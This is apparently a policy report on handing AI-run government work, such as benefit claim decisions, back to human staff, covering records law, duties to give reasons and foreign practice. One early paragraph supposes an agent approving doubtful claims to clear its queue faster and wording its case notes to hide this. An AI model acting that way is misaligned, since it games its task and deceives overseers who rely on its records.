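# Records and Reasons: Whether Government Work Run by AI Could Be Handed Back to People

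## What does handing a government function back to people require?

In a hand-back, human staff take back a function that artificial intelligence (AI) has been performing. The function might be deciding benefit claims, checking tax returns or answering letters about permits. Governments have moved work between groups of workers for as long as they have hired contractors, and US procurement rules provide for it. *Continuity of Services* (1991), a standard clause for federal service contracts, requires a departing contractor to help "a successor, either the Government or another contractor" for up to 90 days. The contractor must train the newcomers, keep enough experienced people on the job to maintain the standard of service, and let the successor interview those people and hire the ones who are willing.

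That clause mostly requires access to people. When the outgoing workforce is software, the successor has nobody to hire and must rely much more on whatever exists in writing.

### Agents, weights and unwritten policy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as opening files, deciding claims and sending letters, without a person prompting each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents. Delegation complicates a hand-back because several agents may have contributed to a single decision on a claim, each handling part of the file.

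Such an agent is usually built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, repeating this many times. Nobody types in rules, so although an engineer can copy the finished weights onto a disk, they cannot read them as a clerk reads a manual. No single weight stands for an income limit or a filing deadline.

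A model can apply a policy that nobody has written down. Suppose a regulation lets a benefits office accept late evidence for "good cause", and the model's instructions only repeat those words. Human staff would work out over the years what counts as good cause, partly in memos and partly in conversation. The model has to give an answer each time, and over thousands of claims its answers will fall into a pattern. Perhaps a stay in hospital nearly always counts and a broken-down car seldom does. That pattern is in effect the office's policy, though no official chose it. It came from the text and past decisions in the model's training data. Replacing the model may change the pattern, even if the office keeps every written instruction.

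### Why a government might want the work back

The plainest reason to hand a function back is system failure. Indiana had a similar experience with an earlier, cruder kind of automation, which the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, recounts from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The state replaced career caseworkers' in-person interviews with Medicaid and food assistance applicants with online forms and a call centre. The call centre's new hires lacked the experience for complex calls and could not keep up with millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50 percent. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Some of the work therefore returned to people, but without a plan and to a shrinking number of employees.

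A vendor can also drop out, a government can change course, or a court can step in. All three happened in 2026 in a dispute over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for other agencies, announced on 27 February that it was taking Anthropic off its lists. It reversed that decision after a federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March. The California judge later ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge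 rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a separate legal provision, let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Agencies coped fairly well with the February order by replacing one AI with another. The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to an OpenAI model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The new model's data ended in May 2024 and the old one's in June 2025, so even a quick switch changed the information the tool had. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, that about 100 engineers had migrated to other coding tools "easily". Neither department handed work back to people, because the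 same people had been doing it with AI's help all along. Switching models would not help where AI agents have been doing the whole job and the objection is to AI doing it at all.

A court could raise that objection. The law professor Michael Karanicolas, in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, warns that one ruling against an enforcement action built on an unreliable AI component could taint years of enforcement that relied on the same system. He wants agencies to plan for retiring AI systems at the time they adopt them.

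The remaining reason for a hand-back is evidence that the AI is pursuing aims nobody authorised. An agent might, for example, approve doubtful claims because approvals clear its queue faster, and word its case notes to hide this. The Anthropic litigation involved a related fear about a vendor. The majority in the September ruling held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that the company might alter Claude's design to stop it performing certain national-security functions. Suspicion of the model itself makes a hand-back harder, because staff would have to doubt the agents' answers and any records the agents wrote. After an ordinary change of policy, by contrast, the agents can run beside the new staff for some weeks and answer their questions.

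### Who would take it

Handing work back also requires staff to take it on, and the US government has been losing staff quickly. According to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), 22 major agencies had a net loss of nearly 256,000 employees, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. The net figure understates the loss of experience, because new hires don't replace the knowledge of experienced staff who left. Nearly 378,000 people left during 2025, and about 127,000 joined.

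The Department of Agriculture (USDA) has shrunk faster than most. Its workforce fell by 20 percent, from about 91,000 to about 73,000, between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Agriculture*. One of its agencies, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, lost 41 percent. The department is also moving thousands of jobs out of the Washington area, and it did not answer GAO's requests for any analysis behind the plan. In *USDA hasn't looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations*, Heckman and Newhouse (2026) found that the department's internal data pointed to significant turnover, and raised doubts about whether new staff could replace seasoned experts.

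Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the department, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". A human in the loop reviews or approves what an AI system does as it works. "We just don't have the resources anymore," Rojas said (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He said staff would have to let the tools do the work and report back. His conditions were that agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only on well-analysed networks under continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, spoke at the same event in favour of keeping humans in the loop.

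This is limited evidence, because Rojas works in IT and security, was speaking at a conference, and did not describe any benefit or inspection programme that agents now run alone. But the reasoning would apply just as well to such a programme. The employee who checks an agent's work is also the one most likely to be able to do that work if the agent stops. An agency that can no longer afford that employee loses both its check on the agent and the person best able to take over.

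### What a successor needs

In an invented example, AI agents at a disability-benefits office decide 1,000 claims a day, and 40,000 claims are open. The government has decided that human staff must take over the work in 90 days, the longest phase-out period in the federal contract clause. The incoming examiners would need six things.

Examiners need the rules in force and the legal authority for each. If the office rounds monthly income down to the nearest dollar, for example, they need to know whether a statute requires it, because only the legislature can change a statutory rule, while a manager can immediately drop one that a programmer chose. They also need the dates on which rules changed, because an older claim may fall under an older rule.

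The people taking over need to know what has arrived in every open case, what the office has asked for, and which deadlines are running. If the files are untidy and it takes half an hour to work out where each claim stands, 40,000 claims would take 20,000 hours. That is roughly 40 people working full time for the entire 90 days before anyone has decided a claim. A reliable status note on each claim would save nearly all of that time.

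Examiners need the reasons for past decisions because claimants appeal, reapply and come up for review. An examiner who does not know why the office refused a claim last year cannot tell whether this year's medical report should change the decision.

People also need procedures for who may sign a decision, when to send a claimant to a doctor, and how to get an urgent payment out. An accurate account of how the agents work might be useless for this purpose, because agents can read a whole file at once and run a dozen checks side by side. If a human examiner decides five claims a day (another invented figure), the office needs 200 examiners to match the agents' output, and those examiners need a division of labour that the agents never had.

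Usable data means claims, evidence and payment details that staff can open, search and correct with tools the office controls. If staff can reach the data only through the agents, they lose access when the agents are removed.

The sixth need is know-how, the practised judgement an experienced examiner uses to notice when a doctor's report looks copied from a template. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. In an office that agents have run for years, there may be no employee left who has it.

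The office needs the open cases and the data most urgently, because if it lacked either, it could not pay anyone on the first morning. It could run for some weeks with a poor grasp of the reasons for its past decisions, though its new ones would be inconsistent.

### Records for scrutiny and records for successors

Government offices already keep many records, and these might cover most of the list. In US law a federal record is recorded information that an agency makes or receives in public business and that it preserves, or ought to preserve, as evidence or for its informational value. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* requires agencies' policies on keeping AI materials, among other things, to "facilitate action by agency officials and their successors in office" and to make possible proper scrutiny by Congress and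 other authorised bodies. The underlying regulation, eCFR's *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business?*, also lists these two aims separately.

The table applies two tests to the invented office. The scrutiny test, which concerns accountability, is whether a decision was lawful, and the succession test is whether someone else could do the work.

| Need | Enough to show that a decision was lawful | Enough for someone else to do the work |
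|---|---|---|
| Rules and authority | The rule the office applied to this claim, with its source | Every rule in force, including those that seldom come up |
| Open cases | Little, unless the delay itself breaks the law | What has arrived, what is missing, which deadlines are running |
| Reasons | Why the office refused this claimant | How the office usually chooses between two lawful outcomes |
| Procedures | Proof that the required steps took place | Steps in an order people can follow, with what to do when one fails |
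| Data | A fixed copy of the file as it stood at the decision | Live data that staff can search, correct and pay from |
| Know-how | Nothing | Practice on real claims, with someone to correct mistakes |

The most fundamental difference is in the row on reasons. Law often leaves an examiner some discretion. Where two doctors disagree about whether a claimant can work, a refusal and an approval may both be lawful, and a court reviewing the refusal will usually ask only whether it fell within the permitted range. A file that shows this is sufficient for the court's review. But a new examiner also has to know where within that range the office normally decides, which even a complete file on a single refusal cannot show. Otherwise, claimants with the same illness will get different answers depending on whether an agent or a person took the case.

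Volume is a further problem. An auditor can sample a few hundred claims and spend months on them, but the examiners taking over need all 40,000 open claims at once, plus general instructions for the ones that arrive next week. An audit trail, the time-ordered log of what a user or system did, can settle almost any dispute about one claim, but it is close to useless as a training manual and becomes less useful as the agents add more decisions to it.

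Accountability records are still useful to a successor. A well-reasoned decision helps trainees as well as courts, and with enough time a team could read several thousand decisions and write the missing guidance from the patterns it found. But the hypothetical office would have to do that reading in the same 90 days it has to hire and train examiners and sort out the open claims.

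## Do an AI agent's actions become official records?

The examiners who take over the hypothetical benefits office can use only what its agents left behind, and records law sets the minimum that the office must have kept. If the office is federal, the main statute is the Federal Records Act, which almost certainly covers the agents' decisions, the letters they send and the standing instructions they work from. It is far less clear whether the Act covers their working notes, their messages to one another and the logs of their actions, although a new examiner would learn more from the notes than from the letters.

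### What the Federal Records Act requires

Section 3101 of the act, which appears in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*, requires the head of each agency to make and preserve records that adequately document its organisation, functions, policies, decisions, procedures and essential transactions. Those records must also supply the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of the people its work directly affects. So an agency can't comply just by keeping whatever records it happens to produce. If it decides claims without recording why, it has arguably failed to document its decisions, even if it never deleted anything.

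Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, information in any form that an agency makes or receives in public business is a record if the agency "or its legitimate successor" has preserved it, or if it is appropriate for preservation. The second condition covers material that an agency threw away but should have kept. But under the regulations in eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), the agency itself judges what is appropriate.

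Finally, the act lets an agency destroy records only by the procedures Congress laid down, according to the U.S. Code's *Procedures for disposal of records exclusive*. In practice, the agency follows a records schedule, an approved rule for how long it keeps a class of records and when it may destroy them. The National Archives issues general schedules for the kinds of records most agencies have and approves separate ones for records particular to an agency. Staff can delete non-record material without asking anyone.

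The regulatory aim of helping officials "and their successors in office" is the closest this body of law comes to a hand-back duty. It fits the human examiners in the benefits office, even though they are not strictly the agent's successors because an agent holds no office. They are agency officials trying to act, and the regulation requires records that help officials act. But it does not specify how much help is enough. A new official normally has colleagues, a supervisor and a routine to rely on, so fairly thin files may be enough. The regulation dates from 2009, and its drafters are unlikely to have considered an entire workforce starting at once with nobody to ask.

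The National Archives has also told agencies how to handle records when functions move between them. In an April 2025 reminder quoted in E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials that public records on Signal* (2025), it told them to separate records from non-records, destroy temporary records only under an approved schedule, and follow the set procedures for transfers. These steps get the files safely to the new agency but don't test whether its staff could do the work from them.

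### The memorandum of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 the National Archives told agencies how the act applies to AI. Its starting point is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. What counts is what the agency does with the material afterwards, and officials should consider six circumstances:

- whether the agency used the material in official business;
- whether it relied on the material in making a decision;
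- whether anyone circulated the material to others;
- whether the agency integrated it into its systems;
- whether the material was under the agency's control;
- whether the agency must keep it for some other business or legal reason.

The National Archives gives these factors no weights, and does not specify how many must be present.

Its examples of likely records include prompts that the agency saves in its own systems and either circulates or uses for official purposes. Outputs that the agency saves and uses in its business are also likely to be records, as are copies of agency records that it used to train AI, and algorithms, models or code written by or for the agency. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are likely not to be records unless the agency has significantly modified them. Query results that nobody acts on are also excluded, as are meeting notes that an employee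 keeps only as a personal reminder.

An AI audit trail may or may not be a federal record. In one of the memorandum's two scenarios, an employee leaves the audit trail on during early research for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses or shares the results, so the trail is probably not a record. In the other, a security department captures an employee's AI log to investigate a suspected misuse of resources, and the captured log becomes a record. An agency can therefore hold a log of everything done in an AI system without holding a federal record.

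Agencies need to keep some records only briefly. The memorandum describes a transitory record as one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need to meet any financial or legal obligation. The agency can destroy it once it is no longer useful. An intermediary record is used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it once the later one exists. The schedule for other AI products depends mainly on the type of record, so an email drafted with AI follows the schedule for emails.

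These short descriptions omit an important condition in the schedule they summarise, the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023). Neither category may include anything required "to initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An intermediary record must also exist only to create a later record, and the agency must keep it until the later record exists or the business need ends, whichever comes last. An official who relied on the memorandum alone could easily destroy something the schedule protects. The risk is greatest in an office where AI makes the decisions, because much of what the agents write is evidence of decision-making.

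The memorandum does not discuss such an office. It lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising documents. A person directs the tool in each, and no example has an agent opening a file, deciding a claim and sending the letter by itself. The National Archives acknowledges this limit, saying that its guidance covers existing uses and that it may issue more as new uses emerge. Until it does, an agency whose AI system works without an employee has to apply rules written for employees who use chatbots.

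### One night in the benefits office

The office's agents process a claim from a warehouse worker with a back injury, and a log records every step. One agent reads the application and two medical reports, lists what it needs to check, and asks a second agent to compare the reports. The family doctor thinks the claimant cannot work, but a hospital specialist thinks a desk job is possible. The second agent writes a one-page note favoring the specialist because the family doctor's examination was 14 months old. It considers ordering a new examination but decides against it. A third agent calculates the claimant's monthly income. The first agent has already drafted an approval, which it discards when the note arrives. It then sends a refusal that tells the claimant only that the medical evidence does not show an inability to work, and updates the case system.

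| Material | Likely status | What a successor loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and medical reports | Record: the office received them and relied on them | The evidence for reconsidering the claim |
| Standing instructions to the agents | Record: the office saved them and uses them officially | The rules the office gave the agents |
| Refusal letter and case-system entry | Record, kept as long as if a person had written them | The outcome and the state of the claim |
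| List of things to check | Transitory record | Little once the claim closes, a good deal before |
| Income calculation | Intermediary record, if the file holds the result and no legal or fiscal duty depends on the working | Which payments the office counts and how it rounds |
| Message between agents and comparison note | Open to dispute | Why the specialist's view prevailed, and why no agent ordered a new examination |
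| Discarded approval | Non-record or intermediary record, unless it contains reasons found nowhere else | A sign that the case was close |
| Log | Non-record until the office captures and uses it | The order of events and a check on the notes |
| Commercial model | Non-record | A way to rerun old claims and study the answers |

The comparison note is the hardest item to classify and the one a new examiner would most want. An office that wanted to delete it could find some support in the regulations. Under eCFR's rule on working files, drafts and rough notes are records if someone made them available to employees other than their creator for official purposes and they add something unique to understanding a decision. The note contains unique information, but only agents have read it, and agents are not employees. The regulations also describe "making" a record as something agency personnel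 do. If the agents run on a vendor's platform and the note stays there, the agency has not necessarily received it, according to the National Archives.

The case for treating the note as a record is stronger. The office used it in official business and relied on it to refuse a claim, which satisfies two of the six factors. The exemption for rough notes covers only those that nobody relied on, and the exemption for personal convenience makes little sense when no person is involved. Under the statute, the question is whether an agency made the information, and the regulation accepts any method of making it. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) says more bluntly that anything used for decision-making or for taking action is a record, even if it is a copy. The regulations also tell agencies to treat material as a record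 when in doubt. The memorandum refers agencies to that regulation but does not repeat the rule about doubt.

If the note is a record, the office cannot delete it as soon as the letter goes out. Under the same questions and answers, an early version is not an intermediary record if it shows decision-making that the final record leaves out. The refusal letter does not mention how old the family doctor's examination was or the option of a new one.

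But the National Archives gives each agency the main responsibility for these judgements, and a manager has to make them once, on a settings page, for 1,000 claims a day. Suppose the manager reads the memorandum's summary, reasonably decides that the notes were only used to write the letters, and has the system delete them every night. After 250 working days, the office would have 250,000 decisions and no notes on how it chose between doctors who disagreed. A team trying to find the pattern in those choices could only compare the medical reports with the outcomes.

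An agent's log becomes a record when the office captures and uses it. New examiners would certainly use the logs, but only after the hand-back began, which might be years after the office decided how long to keep them. By then the office could have lawfully deleted most of them as non-records. An agency that foresees a hand-back can avoid this by deciding that it needs the logs for its own business, because the National Archives tells agencies to treat material they need to retain as a record. The law clearly permits this, but it is harder to argue that the records act requires it. Separate rules on technical logging apply to some systems.

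When a vendor withdraws a version of a commercial model, examiners can no longer test it by giving it old claims with one fact changed and seeing how its answer changes. The loss is otherwise limited, because examiners cannot read the model's weights. The National Archives treats commercial software as a record if an agency modifies it so much that the "coding is unique". It is unclear whether a commercial model that the office trained further would meet that test, because training changes the weights but not the program code. A model built for the agency would count as a record.

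Gaps in the general schedules may help a successor. The schedules cover manuals, testing and system design, but not yet policy documents on an agency's use of AI or datasets kept only to train it. An agency must keep those records unless it has a schedule of its own that allows it to destroy them, so the training data that shaped an in-house model might survive longer than the notes explaining recent refusals.

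### The dispute over the memorandum

The memorandum soon drew criticism. In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published by the legal forum Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) argue that agencies that fail to create records of their dealings with AI effectively shield their decisions from oversight. In a Mastodon post, Marcum (2026) objected that prompts count as records only if they are on agency systems, and that there seemed to have been no chance to comment on the policy.

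The more serious of Marcum's two points is the one about agency systems. If material becomes a record by being saved, an agency can reduce its obligations by saving less. The National Archives could correctly reply that the law requires agencies to document decisions whatever they save. An office that sent refusals without documenting the reasons could still be in breach, even if nothing it deleted was a record. But the memorandum is nearly all about how to classify material that already exists. Although it quotes the duty to create documentation, it gives almost no guidance on what an agency must create when AI does the work.

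Both criticisms are about oversight, and so is a broader demand in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). It argues that the public is entitled to know the prompts, the model's data and its programming, because together they determine what a chatbot produces. By contrast, the standing prompts would be the most useful to a successor, since they are in ordinary language and an examiner could follow many of them directly. Programming and training data would help an engineer far more than someone with 40,000 open claims.

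There is a good case for the memorandum's restraint, starting with the volume of AI use. More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI in May 2026, according to an official cited by Will (2026) in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each asked ten questions on a working day, the government would have 34 million exchanges a day to classify and store. Storing them would cost less than meeting the legal demands that follow. Cox (2026), writing for company lawyers in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t Thinking*, points out that AI speeds up the creation of records as well as the work, and that each record brings a retention period, possible subpoenas and fights over legal privilege. Federal agencies would also have to search this material to answer freedom of information requests. Congress wanted the records system to prevent unnecessary records as well as preserve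 necessary ones.

Past practice is also a reason to limit what counts as a record. When agencies worked on paper, an employee's private jottings were not federal records, and a passing question to a chatbot is much the same. Keeping millions of these questions would only make the useful files harder for a successor to find.

These arguments are convincing for chatbots but weak for agents that decide claims. A thousand one-page notes a day come to roughly three megabytes of plain text, about the size of one phone photo. The comparison with private jottings also fails, because a human examiner who throws away a notepad still remembers the case and can explain it. If an agent's notes are deleted, there may be no other account of its decision. The notes may not describe what really produced the decision, which is a separate and serious problem. A better rule would leave the chatbot exemption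 alone and require an agency to keep the notes and messages behind any decision that a system made by itself.

### Australia, the states and the Army

The National Archives of Australia already works roughly on that principle. Its *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats all AI content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records. But agencies can destroy low-value records as a "normal administrative practice", and the archive expects them to do this with most prompts given to AI assistants. American agencies first decide whether something is a record at all, while Australian agencies assume that it is and decide how long to keep it. For an ordinary chatbot query, the result is much the same.

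They differ more over systems that make decisions with little human oversight. The National Archives of Australia asks agencies to document, as far as possible, how such a system decides in general and how it reached particular decisions. The more an agency relies on the system's decisions, the more it should keep, potentially including prompts, inputs, sources, design and testing records, and the criteria for decisions. If the technology cannot preserve enough evidence, the agency should analyse whether AI is suitable for the job. In the benefits office, this guidance would strongly favour keeping the comparison note and the message that prompted it. But words such as "may" and "potentially" leave agencies a lot of room, and the stated reasons for keeping records are mostly transparency and accountability, along with continuing business needs.

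The state of New South Wales is stricter about where records are kept. The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* treats anything created in government business as a State record, whether it was made by a person, a computer system or AI. Details stored with an AI-generated record must include the software and the prompts, inputs or algorithms used to create it. Staff must save the record in an official recordkeeping system, not just leave it in the AI tool. They must also keep drafts that show how the office reached a decision. The night's note would therefore be kept outside the agents, where a successor needs it to be if the agents are to be switched off.

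Some American states also take a broader view than the federal memorandum. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* classes employees' work-related AI interactions as public records, even if they used a personal account. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, the North Carolina Court of Appeals refused to let a city exclude a survey from the public records law on the grounds that the city's document contained only a link to an outside firm's webspace. That case was not about AI, but the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that material on a vendor's platform might not have reached the agency. State law matters here because states run many of the benefits offices that might use agents.

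The strictest American rule among these came a year before the memorandum. The Department of the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to make sure that all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, are identified, secured and retained as official records. Owners must capture inputs, outputs, iterations, feedback and adaptation. The stated concern is that AI could help people get around recordkeeping rules on a large scale.

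The Army's text is not entirely consistent. It requires owners to retain all interactions as official records, but also to decide which parts of an interaction qualify as official records, based on content, context and purpose. This probably means that owners must capture everything first and sort it later. For a hand-back, that order is better than the federal one, because nobody can reclassify a note that the system never saved. Owners must also document the criteria and reasons for their sorting, so a successor could at least learn what kinds of material the Army chose not to keep. However, the rule refers to "user interactions", so it may not cover messages between two agents, which have no obvious user.

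### Who enforces the duty

The enforcement provisions that the National Archives reproduces from chapter 31 concern records that someone removes, alters or destroys. An agency head who learns of an unlawful loss, or a threatened one, must notify the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, and then act through the Attorney General to recover unlawfully removed records. If the agency head does nothing within a reasonable time, or seems to be involved, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to act and tell Congress.

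A lawsuit works best for recovering a box of files that a departing official took home. It cannot restore a deleted comparison note, and if the agency had classified the note as a non-record, nobody would have reported the loss. These provisions also set out no remedy for an agency that never created adequate documentation. However, under the U.S. Code, the Archivist's determination of whether recorded information is a record binds every federal agency, so a short ruling that AI agents' working notes are records would settle the argument without a new statute.

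Routine oversight depends heavily on agencies' reports about themselves. Agencies complete a records management self-assessment each year. In the 2024 responses, OGIS (2025), the federal office that reviews compliance with freedom of information law, found that nearly half of agencies had found requested records that were past their retention period. That suggests agencies often keep records too long, which would help whoever takes over the work. But a search can find only records that survived, so the figure doesn't show how much agencies destroyed too early.

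Outsiders can press the government to keep records. The watchdog group American Oversight (2025) sued over the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Signal and Google Docs, arguing that the department lacked adequate policies for preserving records. Two senior House Democrats have pressed for records of the president's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*), though a separate law governs presidential records. Members of Congress and watchdog groups complain because they want to find out what officials did. But the examiners who would need the benefits office's notes have not been hired yet, and the notes would be gone by the time they could complain.

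## What must an agency explain when an AI makes the decision?

The warehouse worker whose claim the agents refused may never see the agents' notes, but the office still owes the worker an explanation. A duty to give reasons legally requires a public body to state why it decided as it did. Claimants have an immediate interest in enforcing this duty, so a refusal letter is more likely to exist, and to survive, than an agent's working notes. The letters could be the fullest account of the old decisions that examiners get in a hand-back. How much the letters contain depends on which law applies, and the legal minimum is low.

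### What American law requires

Under the U.S. Code, a federal agency that denies a written application, even in part, must promptly notify the applicant and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". It can omit the statement when it affirms an earlier denial or when the denial is self-explanatory. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, says in its *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) that the statement has to tell the applicant only the general basis of the denial.

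The Constitution requires somewhat more. Welfare and disability benefits count as property if the law entitles every qualifying person to them, and the government can't take property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare case, the Supreme Court required the decision-maker to state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind them, but not to write a full opinion. This rule applies to state governments as well as federal agencies. It does not cover benefits that officials may grant or refuse at their discretion.

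An agency must explain the most when a statute requires it to decide on the record after a hearing. The U.S. Code then requires the decision to include findings, conclusions and the reasons for them on "all the material issues of fact, law, or discretion". In the warehouse worker's case, those reasons would almost certainly include why the specialist's report outweighed the family doctor's. But the agents refused the claim overnight without a hearing, so the worker would get such a decision only on appeal, if at all.

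A letter that meets the lightest of these duties can still fail in court. ACUS gives the example of *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which the Secretary of Labor wrote to a union member to explain a refusal to act on a complaint. The Supreme Court thought the letter might have sufficed as a brief statement of grounds. But the labour statute required a statement of reasons that a court could review, which had to include the essential facts behind the Secretary's inferences.

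### Why lawyers can't supply the reasons later

American courts hold agencies to the reasons they had when they acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. The commission found no fraud but refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It claimed to be applying principles that courts had established.

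The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such principle. The commission then defended its order with a different argument, based on its long experience of reorganisations. The Court refused to consider upholding the order on that basis, because it judged the order only on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". Other institutions get more latitude. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court can affirm a lower court that gave the wrong reasons.

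Suppose the warehouse worker sues, and the office's lawyers want to argue that the family doctor's examination was 14 months old. The court reviews the administrative record, which consists of the materials the agency had before it when it decided. Only the agents' comparison note mentions the examination's age, so the lawyers would want the note in that record. If the office had deleted it, the argument would look like one the lawyers thought of afterwards. *Chenery* therefore gives agencies a practical reason to keep notes that records law may let them delete. But agencies usually leave internal deliberations out of the record, and a court might treat the note as part of those deliberations. The incentive is also weak for the great majority of claims, which nobody takes to court.

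An agency that loses under *Chenery* can often try again. The commission rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, and four years after the first decision the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. If a court sent a batch of claims back to the benefits office during a hand-back, the human examiners could decide them again and give their own reasons. They would not have to reconstruct the agents' reasoning, but each claim would take about as long as a new one.

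### England and the European Union

In England, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but there are many exceptions. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets them out. A statute may impose the duty, courts usually imply it for decisions of a judicial kind, and fairness may require it in other circumstances. In *Doody*, a case about the length of prison terms, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working".

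English courts are sometimes more forgiving than American ones about late explanations. If an official had to give reasons when making a decision, English courts ordinarily won't let the official add to or change them later. But where nobody gave reasons at the time, the courts have sometimes accepted an explanation in later correspondence. Sales thinks courts should be more willing to accept late explanations for automated decisions, because producing reasons at the time could slow the systems down. But he also thinks courts should examine late reasons closely when the responsible official can't explain the result.

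The point about speed is already out of date, since a current AI model can write a page of reasons in seconds. An office that planned to explain its decisions only when someone complained would also be poorly prepared to hand the work back to people, because it would need the agents to explain the decisions and might have switched them off by then.

English law may help a successor more through its rules on who decides. Sales warns that where Parliament has given a discretionary power to a particular official, using an automated system without that official's oversight may be unlawful. The official would have to be able to show that the oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they had considered all the relevant data. An office that met this standard would still employ people who read files and could decide claims. Sales also expects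 litigation to draw more heavily on design documents, and notes that digital systems typically need training manuals and plain-language documentation. New staff could also use these documents to learn the work.

Claimants might have little recourse if human examiners then decided differently from the agents. English courts have sometimes held the state to an internal policy it had adopted, but equal treatment is not a free-standing rule of administrative law. Claimants would find it hard to argue that a pattern in the agents' answers was an adopted policy if no official had chosen it.

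Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own institutions and agencies, rather than national ones, to give reasons for their decisions, so a national benefits office's duty to do so would come mainly from national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does bind such an office. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, and Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

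The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) settled much of what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

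An explanation of what would have changed the result would be unusually helpful to a new examiner, because it identifies the facts that decided the case. But the customer has to ask for it, and it covers only one person's data. The decision could also fall outside Article 22 if an official was genuinely involved in making it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, lets people obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits. Amendments in July 2026 postponed most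 duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but the delay may still hold it up in practice.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but still expects it to be useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC judges an explanation by whether it lets people effectively challenge a decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). An explanation could do that without helping anyone decide the next claim.

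### Nevada's appeal decisions

Nevada has bought an AI tool to draft decisions on unemployment benefit appeals, including the reasons. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision. The pandemic left the state's employment department with more than 40,000 undecided appeals. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for the tool, and its total cost has since reached $2.6 million.

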